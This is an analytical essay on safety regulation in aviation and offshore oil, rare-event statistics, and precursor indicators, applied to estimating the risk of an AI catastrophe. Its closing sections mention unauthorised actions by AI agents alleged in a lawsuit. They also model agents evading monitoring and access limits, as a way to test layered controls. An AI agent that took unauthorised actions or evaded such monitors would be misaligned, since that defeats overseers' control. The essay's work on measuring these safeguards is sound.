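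CASA replied in August 2017 that it was developing sector profiles and working to use them more in deciding what inspectors should examine. The ATSB was satisfied that CASA had acted on both findings since 2009, but noted that inspectors were still using the planning form from 2004–2009, which didn't mention hazards or controls.

Australia's national audit office, the ANAO, then examined CASA's inspections from July 2018 to December 2021. CASA had begun work on sector profiles in 2014, but had finished only seven of 14 when it changed its approach in August 2021. To plan inspections, it sorted operators and other certificate holders into three groups according to how bad an accident could be:

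| Group | Possible consequences | Holders, 2021–22 | Planned inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Higher | 271 | Continuous contact |
| B | Neither higher nor lower | 1,747 | Ranked by time since the last inspection, operator characteristics and past results |
| C | Lower | 180 | None |

The ANAO found that CASA considered neither likelihood nor the risks in sector profiles when it assigned these groups. On the published criteria, small charter operators and small scheduled operators both seem to belong in group B, so the elevenfold difference in their accident rates had no effect at this stage. An operator's own record could still move it up the ranking. The ANAO noted that regulators in New Zealand and Canada used likelihood and a wider set of indicators, including sector trends.

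CASA also planned, from July 2019, to use the profiles to help set "key focus areas" for each sector every year, and to direct 80% of its inspection effort towards them. It published none for 2019–20 and published those for 2020–21 only in November 2020, after the pandemic had made older data a poor guide. For 2021–22 CASA relied largely on the judgement of its inspection staff. The ANAO concluded that the delays had limited CASA's ability to target known risks.

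CASA told the auditors that it gave more weight to consequences because the government expected it to focus on the travelling public. That is a fair reason to watch airlines closely, but it doesn't explain why a finding from a sector profile should not affect the order in which CASA inspects 1,747 group B holders. CASA agreed to all seven recommendations and said it would address likelihood when it reviewed its planning process.

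The number of inspections also matters, because a regulator has to examine a firm to check its controls. CASA completed 1,634 surveillance events in 2018–19 and 769 in 2020–21. The pandemic explains part of the fall, but the ANAO found that the decline had started earlier.

### New Zealand's 47 actions

The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (CAA NZ) wrote a separate plan for carrying out the 47 actions in its *Helicopter and Small Aeroplane Operations Sector Risk Profile*. For each action, the plan lists coordinators, the resources needed and a way to measure success. For example, operators were to hold a debrief after every flight by December 2020. CAA NZ would look for evidence of debriefs in each operator's safety management system and for better answers in an annual survey. These measures show whether firms have adopted the practice. CAA NZ also hoped for fewer incidents involving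 poorly prepared crews, but the plan sets no figure for the reduction.

About 50 people met on 18 March 2019 to review progress. They had one day, so they chose five of the nine risks and postponed the other four, which account for 20 of the 47 actions.

The May 2019 report labels each action "active", meaning done or under way, or "scoping", meaning in the early stages of design and implementation. A count of those labels gives:

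| Status | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Active | 9 |
| Partly active, partly scoping | 4 |
| Scoping | 34 |

Seven of the nine active entries were essentially the same action, introducing a safety management system (SMS), which the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (CAA NZ) listed under several risks. Operators had to submit their SMS plans by 30 July 2018 and have a system in place by an approved certification date. The other two entries were for the authority itself to explain its enforcement decisions and inform drone operators of the rules. So the clearest progress was on an action that already had a deadline and on tasks the regulator could do itself. Many other actions depended on firms or industry groups that had less reason to hurry.

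The report's appendices add participants' own ratings for actions under the five risks they reviewed. The scale is too coarse to show how much they had finished, because the top rating covers actions that are "on-track or complete", while the bottom one covers actions that haven't started, are off track or are no longer a priority.

Participants also agreed on 12 next actions. Seven are guidance, education or promotion, such as advice on managing fatigue. The others include reviewing a rule on pilots who command flights under supervision and strengthening oversight of operators' finances. The appendix leaves the specific initiatives to later discussions between the authority and the sector. It also gives no owner or date for any of the 12 actions, a step back from the original plan, which had both.

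### Australia's current profiles

In August 2021, CASA decided to replace its long profile reports with shorter documents, published by sector working groups that would meet every 18 months. CASA's *bowtie risk analysis and sector safety risk profiles publications search* lists profiles from 2023 for smaller and larger aeroplanes, small and larger helicopters, and aerial firefighting. CASA added profiles for parachuting, flight instruction, drones and two kinds of aerodrome in 2024, and for business aviation, ballooning and ground handling in 2025.

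CASA seems to have become faster at publishing the profiles. The one for larger aeroplanes came out 13 months after its workshop in August 2022, and the one for controlled aerodromes took about six months. The business aviation profile took three months, from a workshop in February 2025 to publication on 12 May. CASA may have found it harder to keep to the 18-month cycle. When it added ground handling in July 2025, the listed profiles for aeroplanes were nearly two years old, although the working groups could have met without publishing a new edition.

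The business aviation workshop found problems in five areas:

- **Fatigue:** operators need safety education and recommended limits on flight and duty time, and cabin crew need attention as well as pilots.
- **Airspace:** controllers at Bankstown, near Sydney, sometimes force aircraft on a visual approach out of controlled airspace. Participants also raised cyberattacks on weather providers.
- **Aerodromes:** some have no de-icing, and pilots can't always confirm that they have switched on the runway lights by radio.
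- **Ground services:** aircraft suffer damage on the ground, fuel may be unavailable and handling agents vary in capability.
- **Regulation:** operators don't know about all the exemptions and approvals that CASA can offer.

Operators could act on several of these immediately, for example by confirming that fuel is available before they leave. But the list is much less detailed than the small-aeroplane register and has no ratings, owners or dates. An operator has to work out the causes and controls itself, which is easier for an airline with a safety department than for a company with one jet.

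### Evidence that profiles work

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a profile on accidents. The ANAO examined whether CASA planned and carried out inspections properly, but did not assess whether flying became safer. The ATSB's findings also concern the inspection process. New Zealand's progress ratings are people's own judgements of how far they had got with their actions.

New Zealand's *Medium and Large Aircraft Air Transport* survey, run by the CAA, also asks operators whether they consider the actions on 11 sector risks effective. It takes about ten minutes and is open even to people who aren't directly involved in the actions. The CAA uses the answers to gauge the sector's confidence. That confidence may be justified, but a popular action that prevents no accidents could score as well as an effective one.

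An accident study would have few cases to work with, since the Australian small-aeroplane sector averaged about 13 accidents a year. If a profile prevented a fifth of them, the yearly count would fall to about ten, but chance alone often moves a count of that size by three or four.

An evaluation would also need a comparison group, but a regulator publishes a profile to every firm in the sector at once. Comparing accidents before and after publication doesn't solve this, because governments introduced safety management system (SMS) requirements and new charter rules in the same years, and the pandemic changed both the amount of flying and the number of inspections. Incident reports are a poor substitute for accident data because better reporting raises the count.

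Researchers would also need to know which firms used the profile, and they could use assurance mapping to find out. A regulator could collect a sample of firms' registers before publication and again a year later, and count how many relevant risks and controls the firms had added. Inspectors could then check whether the new controls existed. If the regulator chose at random which firms to visit first, it could compare them with the firms still waiting and measure the effect of the mapping visits on firms' controls within a year or two, even in a sector with no accidents.

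## What few or no accidents can show

Even several fatal accidents may give only a rough estimate of a sector's accident rate. According to figures from Lin and colleagues, Australia's small aeroplanes had seven fatal accidents in about 3.42 million flight hours from 2006 to 2014, or about 2 per million hours. Whether a mistake kills someone depends partly on luck, so the same pilots in the same aeroplanes could easily have had four fatal accidents, or ten.

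Statisticians usually describe this kind of luck with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is *λ* and the exposure is *T*, the expected number of events is *λT*, and the probability of exactly *k* events is:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λT*) × (*λT*)^*k* / *k*!

The upper end of the 95% interval comes from an expected count of 14.4 accidents, which gives a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer. The lower end comes from an expected count of 2.8, which gives a 2.5% chance of seven or more. Dividing both counts by 3.42 million hours gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.2 fatal accidents per million hours. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, provided the two Poisson assumptions hold.

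The interval is narrower relative to the rate when events are common. For all 115 accidents in the sector, it runs from 28 to 40 per million hours. For a single row of the register, such as a risk that caused one fatal accident in those nine years, it runs from 0.007 to 1.6 per million hours, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. On a matrix with tenfold steps, that range covers at least three likelihood categories.

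### The rule of three

Some common formulas give misleading results when there are no events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for estimating catastrophic losses from AI, estimates the rate of observed events as the count divided by the time, and the variance of that estimate as the rate divided by the time. If the count is zero, both are zero, which taken literally would mean that there is no risk and no uncertainty about it.

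The Poisson formula gives a more sensible answer. The probability of no events is e^(−*λT*), which falls as the rate rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is down to 5%:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *λ* ≈ 3/*T*

This is the "rule of three", which also works for separate trials, such as operations or test runs. After *n* trials without an event, the limit is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

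*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. This is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. The upper limit on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

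AI researchers can run into the same problem in their tests. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models used tools that failed at random, at preset rates. At the three lowest rates, 1 in 1,000 or less, none of the 90 test cells contained a failure. Each cell had only 50 trials, so even at a rate of 1 in 1,000 it had a 95% chance of containing no failures. The rule of three would have shown that 50 trials were too few, since 50 trials without a failure only put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6%.

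The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before relying on a report of zero events. If they would have caught only half the events, the limit doubles to 6/*T*. An AI catastrophe would be hard to miss, but people might not recognize that AI contributed to it.

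### Twelve developers and three clean years

Suppose that 12 frontier AI developers each operate for three years without causing a catastrophe. That makes 36 developer-years, so the upper limit on the catastrophe rate is 3/36, or about 0.083 per developer-year, which is one a year across all 12 developers.

Hardly anyone thinks the true rate is that high, but the record can't exclude it at the 95% level. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 per developer-year, the sector would need 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take 12 firms 250 years. Even that rate might not satisfy the public, because the sector would still have an 11% chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade.

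The record also does little to distinguish between rates below the limit. The probability of 36 developer-years without an accident is 70% if the rate is 1 in 100 per developer-year, and 96% if it is 1 in 1,000. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should end up only 58% confident in the lower one.

An upper limit is a poor number to enter in a risk register as a likelihood. Every kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened gets the same limit, so the limits can't be used to rank the rows. They also can't be added, because ten such rows would total 0.83 per developer-year, although the limit for all ten kinds together is still 0.083.

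Winkler and colleagues show that using the limit as an estimate isn't even reliably cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. If doctors had used the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at less than 2%. A best estimate of that rate, based on expert advice as well as the 13,000 results, put her chance at about 5%, so using the limit would have made a sick child look more likely to be healthy.

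### What a prior adds

To get a best estimate from a clean record, an analyst has to add some view of which rates were plausible beforehand. In Bayesian statistics this is the prior. For a Poisson rate, the usual choice is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to *λ*^(*a*−1) × e^(−*bλ*). Multiplying it by the Poisson probability of *k* events in exposure *T* gives another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *T* in place of *b*. Its mean is the new estimate:

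(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of *a* events in *b* developer-years. Here are four priors and the estimates they give after 36 clean years:

| Prior | *a* | *b* | Mean before | Mean after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | Undefined | 0.014 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | Undefined | 0.028 |
| Around 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
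| Probably negligible, possibly high | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00022 |

Analysts often choose the Jeffreys or uniform prior because they want the data to determine the estimate. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to low ones, using a rule that doesn't depend on how the analyst expresses the rate. Both are supposed to be neutral, yet the uniform prior gives an estimate of one catastrophe every three years across the sector, twice the Jeffreys estimate of one every six.

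Winkler and colleagues found that the choice of prior matters a lot when there are no events, and concluded that such an analysis can't be called objective. With plenty of events, the choice would hardly matter. They also point out that the neutral priors for a probability put half their weight on values above 50%, which is absurd for a rare side effect. The uniform prior for a rate has a similar fault, because it treats 10 to 11 catastrophes per developer-year as no less plausible than 0 to 1.

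People who agree on the average risk beforehand can still disagree about how reassuring a clean record is. The last two priors in the table have the same mean, but someone with the first of them hardly changes their estimate, because 36 years is very little compared with 1,000. Someone with the second thinks the rate is probably close to zero but could be high. The clean record counts against the high values, so their estimate falls by almost four-fifths.

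Analysts can deal with this by reporting a range. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) gives a method for events that a robot has never experienced. The analyst states only a few facts about the rate and calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any prior consistent with them could produce. Suppose a workshop agrees only that there is a 90% chance that the rate is below 1 in 100 per developer-year and a 10% chance that it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. After 36 developer-years without an accident, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.0003 to 0.011, a wide range that reflects how little the workshop agreed on.

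### Pooling the firms

The figure of 0.083 comes from pooling the 12 firms' records. A single firm with three years free of catastrophes has an upper limit of one catastrophe a year. Applying the lower figure to each firm means assuming that all 12 have the same risk, because the pooled record limits only their combined rate. That combined rate would be at the same limit if 11 firms had no risk and the twelfth had a rate of one catastrophe a year.

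Partial pooling is a compromise between treating firms as identical and treating them as unrelated. It assumes that each firm has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution that all the firms share. The analyst estimates *a* and *b* from all the records, and then estimates each firm's rate as a weighted average:

*w* × (the firm's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the sector's rate), where *w* = *T* / (*b* + *T*)

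Suppose one Australian operator had one of the seven fatal accidents in its nine years of flying. Its own record gives a rate of one every nine years, but all 180 operators together averaged one per 231 operator-years over the same period. If *b* is 50 years, the operator's own record gets 15% of the weight and its estimated rate is one every 49 years. For an operator with no fatal accidents, the estimate is about one every 270 years, which is more believable than an estimate that it will never have one.

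This keeps a regulator from overreacting to one unlucky firm or trusting a small firm that has had no accidents only because it has flown so little. The regulator has to assume that the firms' rates come from the same distribution, that they count events in the same way, and that nothing known in advance suggests that some are riskier than others. Charter and scheduled operators would not meet the last condition, so an analyst should pool them separately or include the difference in the model.

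Partial pooling does little to improve estimates of AI catastrophe rates, because the analyst estimates how much firms differ by comparing their counts, and every count is zero. If all 12 firms had equal exposure, they would get the same estimate, and the prior would mostly determine it. The method is more useful for events common enough that firms' records differ, though 12 firms are still a small sample for estimating how much firms vary.

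### Where the assumptions fail for AI

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines arguments that certain physics experiments are safe, warns that a very small risk bound is no more reliable than the theoretical assumptions behind it. The calculations so far assume a constant rate and independent firms, and they count catastrophes without considering their size, all of which is doubtful for AI.

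AI models change, so the rate probably does too. No developer will keep a model unchanged for the 250 years that the earlier calculation requires. If only the last six months of models resemble the ones in use now, the relevant record is 6 developer-years instead of 36, and the limit rises to 0.5 per developer-year, or six catastrophes a year for the sector. If instead the rate doubles every year, the limit after three clean years is 3.4 catastrophes in the fourth. The limit is the same if the rate per agent run stays constant but the number of runs doubles every year. Rates can also fall as controls improve, but we can't tell from a clean record whether they are rising or falling.

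Firms can also fail together. If several developers depend on the same software library, cloud provider or training technique, one fault could affect them all. Let *s* be the share of each firm's risk that comes from causes that hit all 12 at once. The sector then has separate failures at a rate of 12(1 − *s*)*λ* and common failures at a rate of *sλ*. After three clean years, the limit on each firm's rate is:

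1 / (12 − 11*s*) per year

The limit is 0.083 if the 12 firms have no risk in common, 0.15 if half their risk is in common, and 1 if all of it is. Moderate dependence therefore raises the limit less than one might expect. It has more effect on the size of a disaster, because the other firms can help when one fails separately, but none can when all fail together. An analyst can't estimate *s*, the share of risk in common, from a record with no failures.

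Expected harm also depends on the average loss, which is hard to estimate when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose losses start at $1 million and each tenfold increase in size makes an event about 12.6 times rarer. A typical loss is then about $2 million, but the average is $11 million. Half of that average comes from losses above $1 billion, which make up one event in 2,000. A sector that recorded 100 incidents would have a 95% chance of seeing no loss above $1 billion.

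More incident data would improve the estimate of the average loss only slowly. Carpenter and colleagues calculate the uncertainty in that average from the variance of individual losses, but the variance in this example is infinite, so their formula gives no usable margin of error. Nobody knows whether AI losses follow this pattern, but it is at least plausible, because the same fault could disable one company's website or a service used by millions.

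### What a clean record licenses

Three years without a catastrophe are good evidence against very high rates. If the sector averaged two catastrophes a year, the chance of having none in three years would be only about 1 in 400, so anyone who forecast that rate should revise it. This conclusion applies to models like the ones in use during those years, with the controls then in place.

A record of few or no accidents doesn't show that the controls were unnecessary. They may have prevented a catastrophe, or there may never have been much to prevent, and the record would look the same either way. Such a record also doesn't show that the risk is low, that one developer is safer than another, or that the next model will be as safe as the last.

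A clean record also does little to support a developer's theoretical argument that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the calculation gives one in a million per developer-year, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. After 36 clean developer-years, the chance of a flaw falls only from 1% to 0.97%. To reduce it much further, the developer would have to test the steps of the argument, for instance by checking how often a safeguard fails when an agent tries to get past it.

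## Using precursors to track the risk of rare accidents

Norway's offshore oil and gas industry has too few major accidents to show whether it is becoming safer, so its regulator counts their precursors and gives each one a weight, which is the average number of deaths expected when a precursor of that type occurs. The regulator publishes the results in an annual survey called RNNP, from the Norwegian for "risk level in Norwegian petroleum activity". The US nuclear regulator has a related method for reactors, and Britain's rail industry has its Precursor Indicator Model.

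### Why Norway began counting

*Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) traces the survey to a dispute in the late 1990s. Union representatives and the authorities feared that offshore risk was rising and claimed that safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while company managers claimed that it had never been better. The comparison was serious because major accidents killed more than 170 people between 1970 and 1985, 123 of them on the Alexander Kielland platform in 1980.

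The usual statistics were not enough to settle the argument. According to Havtil (2026), the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, the industry had relied heavily on the frequency of injuries that led to lost working time, which covers only a small part of safety. A company can prevent many of these injuries, such as sprained ankles, without making a blowout any less likely.

Havtil's predecessor started the project in 1999, under a new Safety Forum of unions, employers and authorities. The first report came out in 2001 and covered 1996 to 2000. Vinnem says that employers and unions quickly accepted its figures as fact. He is not a neutral judge of the project's success, because he developed the method and coordinated the reports for the first decade, but companies and unions have continued to take part for 25 years.

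Vinnem calls the Safety Forum the "owner" of the survey and says it approves each report and each change of method. Havtil, which conducts the survey, says only that the forum comments on the method and results and recommends further work. On either account, unions and employers can object to the method before it produces a result that one of them dislikes.

Operating companies and vessel owners supply much of the data, including reports of gas leaks and of ships on a collision course. Havtil takes data on well incidents from its own databases, and for structural damage it uses both sources. It checks the companies' reports against its incident register, and a group of specialists from companies and universities reviews the data and conclusions. According to Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the survey's main report, staff find some minor errors every year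 and correct earlier years' data where necessary. The checks are not fully independent, because Havtil's databases also depend on what the companies report.

### The weighted indicator

Havtil combines ten types of precursor into a "total indicator" for major accidents. If *N* is the number of precursors of one type, *w* is their weight and *H* is the number of hours worked, the indicator is:

*R* = (*N*₁*w*₁ + *N*₂*w*₂ + *N*₃*w*₃ + …) / *H*

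The methods report, *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 Norsk sokkel*, explains how Havtil calculates the weights. An analyst starts with the precursor and lists the possible outcomes, such as a leak that disperses, a leak that catches fire, and a fire that spreads. The analyst then multiplies each outcome's probability by the deaths it would cause and adds up the results to get the weight. For the least serious well incidents, Havtil puts the chance of a blowout at 0.002. A blowout on a mobile rig kills 0.30 people on average, so the weight is 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.0006 deaths.

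Here is an invented year with larger weights:

| Precursor | Number | Weight | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas leak | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| Well incident | 15 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Serious event | 1 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Total | 21 | | 0.375 |

If the same 21 precursors happened every year with the same controls in place, they would cause about three deaths every eight years. Norway's yearly total is close to 40 million working hours, which makes the rate 0.94 expected deaths per 100 million hours.

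More than half of the total comes from one event, so the indicator can change sharply from year to year. If serious events followed a Poisson distribution with an average of one a year, 37% of years would have none, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more. With the other precursors unchanged, the total would be 0.175 in years with none, 0.375 in years with one and at least 0.575 in the rest, even though the underlying risk was the same.

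Havtil therefore also publishes a three-year average. If the year in the table falls between two years without a serious event, the average is (0.175 + 0.375 + 0.175) / 3, or about 0.24. The serious event raises the average by 0.067 for three years instead of raising a single year by 0.2. When the event drops out of the average, the average falls again, which doesn't by itself mean that safety has improved.

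This problem gets worse as an industry gets safer, because each remaining event makes up more of the total. Havtil (2025) made this point in its report for 2024 and advised readers to pay less attention to single years and more to the trend.

### Twenty-five years of results

The number of precursors fell by more than half in the survey's first dozen years and has changed little since:

| Year | Precursors |
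| --- | --- |
| First years after 2000 | About 100 a year |
| 2002 (the peak) | 120 |
| Most years from 2013 to 2022 | Just under 40 |
| 2023 | 26 |
| 2024 | 32 |
| 2025 | 32 |

The 2025 count consists of 15 well incidents, six cases of structural damage, five gas leaks, three ships on a collision course and three collisions with vessels serving the platforms. The summary and main reports both give a total of 32, which matches the sum of these categories, but a Havtil press release gives 34.

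These counts are reasonably comparable over time. Havtil includes only gas leaks of at least 0.1 kg per second, and it has corrected old figures as errors came to light. It changed how it classifies well incidents when it published the data for 2015, but this affects the incidents' weights more than their number. Activity also varies. Working hours rose by about 8% in 2025, so an unchanged count of 32 means the rate per hour worked fell by about 7%.

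The fall from 100 to under 40 is far too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the low count in 2023. An industry that averages 35 precursors a year has about a 7% chance of recording 26 or fewer in a year. Vinnem warned that the drop might be temporary, and the count went back up in 2024.

Nobody died in an accident offshore in 2025, although a worker died at the onshore plant at Mongstad. Death counts like this depend on what the survey covers. The survey excludes training flights, so it doesn't count the rescue helicopter crash that killed one person off the island of Sotra in February 2024. Havtil also leaves all helicopter incidents out of the total indicator, even though it says that helicopters account for a large share of the risk to offshore workers.

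The total indicator, set at 100 for 2005, rose in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025, while the three-year average has levelled off after a long decline. The fall in 2025 is a little surprising, because that year included a serious well incident on the drilling rig Deepsea Bollsta and 2024 had no such event. During a cutting operation, water mixed with gas surged up through the drill floor, and the gas spread to several parts of the rig. Havtil weighted this event individually, taking into account that the volume released was limited and the rig was mobile. The increase in working hours and the smaller number of structural failures probably also contributed to the fall.

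### The plateau

Vinnem finds that gas leaks, serious injuries, equipment tests and workers' survey answers all improved until about 2013, then improved little or not at all. He thinks the fall in the oil price is a likely cause, though he says nobody has established the link. Suppliers had to renegotiate their contracts, and the consultancy Safetec concluded in a 2023 study that the new terms would increase the risk to workers. Vinnem also mentions companies that settle for "good enough", a sharp fall in safety research, the regulator's new duties, such as offshore wind, and the weaker safety incentives of one dominant company.

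The timing doesn't fit the oil-price explanation very well. Vinnem dates the fall in oil prices to 2013, but they stayed above $100 a barrel until the middle of 2014. By then the precursor count had already reached its low level. Cheaper oil could explain why the count didn't fall further, but not why it first stopped falling. Havtil's explanation is that systematic improvement is harder at the level the industry has reached.

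Counts this small can also look flat when the underlying rate has changed modestly. At 35 precursors a year, two five-year periods would have about 175 each, and chance alone could produce a difference of 37. The data can therefore rule out a large improvement since 2013, but not a 10% improvement.

One of Vinnem's proposals for reviving the survey is a broader indicator that would combine major accidents with injuries, equipment tests, working conditions and safety climate. This would use far more data, but someone would have to decide how many failed valves should count the same as one poor survey score. The present indicator avoids that problem because all its weights are in expected deaths. Vinnem accepts that the broader version would be harder to explain.

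He would also publish results for each large and medium-sized operator. At present, companies appear under codes, and each knows only its own. Companies have too few precursors to compare them on those alone, but enough equipment tests and survey answers. He would extend the survey to offshore wind, carbon dioxide storage and seabed mining, but would leave out cyberattacks and other security threats because the industry can't discuss them openly. AI developers would face the same difficulty from the start, since many of their precursors are security breaches.

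Vinnem reports that trust between the parties has declined along with the rate of improvement. In 2025, according to Havtil's annual report, the energy ministry set up a group of unions, employers and authorities to write, as far as possible, a shared account of offshore safety. RNNP was originally created for the same purpose, so sharing data evidently doesn't resolve such disagreements permanently.

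### How the US nuclear regulator weights an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That accident had a clear precursor in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake at nearly full power.

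Havtil gives most precursors of the same type the same weight, but the NRC calculates a separate weight for each event, using a risk model of the plant where it happened. This weight is the probability of core damage (overheating that damages the reactor's fuel), not a number of deaths.

Some precursors are disturbances that the plant has to respond to, such as a loss of power from the grid. The analyst sets the probability of that disturbance to 1 in the model, marks the equipment that failed as failed, and leaves everything else at its normal failure rate. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage. Suppose a plant loses grid power and one of its two diesel generators doesn't start. If the other generator has a 5% chance of failing, a backup pump 10%, and the crew's attempt to restore power 10%, the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. If the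 first generator had started but still had a 5% chance of failing later, the probability would have been 1 in 40,000.

Other precursors are faults that go unnoticed for a while, with no disturbance in that time. The analyst calculates how much the fault raised the yearly probability of core damage and multiplies that increase by how long the fault lasted. If a broken pump raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and nobody notices for three months, the result is 0.00009 × 0.25, or about 1 in 44,000. RNNP has no equivalent calculation, because its total indicator leaves out faults that cause no leak or other recorded event.

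The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a cavity through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, and in the next two decades it classed no other event as significant. The closest was in August 2020, when a windstorm cut grid power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and debris began to clog its cooling water supply. The NRC's estimate was about 8 in 10,000.

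The cavity at Davis-Besse was about 6,000 times more dangerous than an event at the 1-in-a-million threshold. The NRC can tell the two apart because it has a detailed model of every plant, built on decades of records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

### Where the method fails

**Wrong weights.** Havtil based its current weights on 23 risk analyses of individual installations, and these disagree widely. For gas leaks, its methods report lists estimates for eight manned installations:

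| Leak rate | Lowest and highest estimate | Average of the eight | Weight Havtil uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 1 kg/s | 0 to 0.0037 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 |
| 1 to 10 kg/s | 0.0011 to 0.021 | 0.0070 | 0.0139 |
| Over 10 kg/s | 0.018 to 0.163 | 0.089 | 0.121 |

Havtil describes its weights as averages of the listed values, but they are 1.4 to 2.2 times the plain average of these eight. The estimates for ships on a collision course vary even more, with the highest about 600 times the lowest. When Havtil revised its weights in 2020, it cut the weight for these ships by 85% for most types of installation.

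Havtil's staff set some of the numbers by judgement. Its drilling specialists estimated the chance that a well incident turns into a blowout, and Havtil individually sets the weights of the most serious events, which dominate the total. In the invented example, changing the serious event's weight from 0.2 to 0.05 would cut the year's total from 0.375 to 0.225.

The trend is more reliable than the level. If every weight were twice as high as it should be, an index with 2005 set at 100 would be the same. An error in the weight of one type of precursor relative to another would still distort the index. Havtil applied the 2020 weights to every year back to 2000, so revising the weights didn't create a false improvement.

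Precursor data can also help set the weight given to each precursor. None of the gas leaks that companies have reported to the survey caught fire, and the last leak of that size to do so was in November 1992. Vinnem's figures suggest well over 300 leaks since 2000. By the rule of three, that puts the average chance of ignition below about 1%. Norway obtained this limit on one step of the sequence without waiting for an explosion.

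Havtil expects some under-reporting, but says that earlier checks found too little to change its main conclusions. It has asked offshore workers whether they feel pressure not to report events that might "mess up the statistics", and their answers improved between 2023 and 2025. An increase in reporting can distort a trend as much as a decrease. Reported helicopter incidents rose sharply between 2013 and 2015, and Havtil attributes much of the rise to individual operators reporting more, most likely because they had begun to rate trivial events as minor ones. One useful check is to look separately at events that are hard to hide, as the survey's first report did with leaks above 1 kg per second.

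**Controls that decay.** Using a fixed weight means assuming that the controls work as well as they did when the weight was calculated. Companies regularly test their controls and report the results, which Havtil publishes separately from the total indicator. In 2025, the total indicator fell, but several kinds of safety valve failed more often than the industry's own standard allows, and the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled. Havtil has found that installations with more overdue repairs tend to have more incidents, so the backlog may be a better guide to the next few years than the indicator.

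**Accidents without a known precursor.** In 2015 a wave smashed the cabin windows of the rig COSL Innovator and killed one person. This was the only death between 2005 and 2025 from an event type included in the total indicator. Havtil files it under structural damage, a category made up mainly of cracks and mooring failures, which would have given little warning that a wave could break the windows. Major structural accidents are too rare to show a trend, so Havtil assumes that they rise and fall with minor ones. That assumption is reasonable for cracks but weaker for an accident that happens in a new way.

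### The missing weights for AI

Frontier AI developers can count precursors, such as the 80 or so unauthorised actions alleged in California's suit against OpenAI. But they have nothing like Norway's 23 risk analyses or the NRC's plant models, so they cannot defensibly estimate how likely each precursor was to end in catastrophe. Eighty such events would amount to 0.00008 expected catastrophes if the average probability were 1 in a million, or 0.08 if it were 1 in 1,000, and no one can currently show which is closer to the truth.

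The record so far rules out only very high average weights. Eighty precursors without a catastrophe put the upper limit at 3/80, or nearly 4%. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, developers would need three million similar precursors without a catastrophe.

Developers could make more progress by splitting the weight into steps and measuring each one, as with the ignition of gas leaks. For example, an agent's attempt at an unauthorised action causes serious harm only if monitoring misses it, technical limits on the agent's access fail, and staff don't stop it in time. A developer can test all three safeguards by staging such attempts and recording what happens. Offshore companies already do this kind of testing on a large scale. In 2024, they ran an average of 417 fire detector tests on each of 73 Norwegian installations, with a mean failure rate of 0.1%.

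Suppose the tests show that monitoring misses 5% of unauthorised actions, the limits fail 10% of the time and staff are too slow 20% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three fail. But that assumes the failures are independent, and an agent that can evade the monitoring may also be good at getting around the limits. If the limits fail half the time when monitoring has already failed, the chance rises to 1 in 200. The developer therefore has to test the controls together, with agents that are trying to defeat them.

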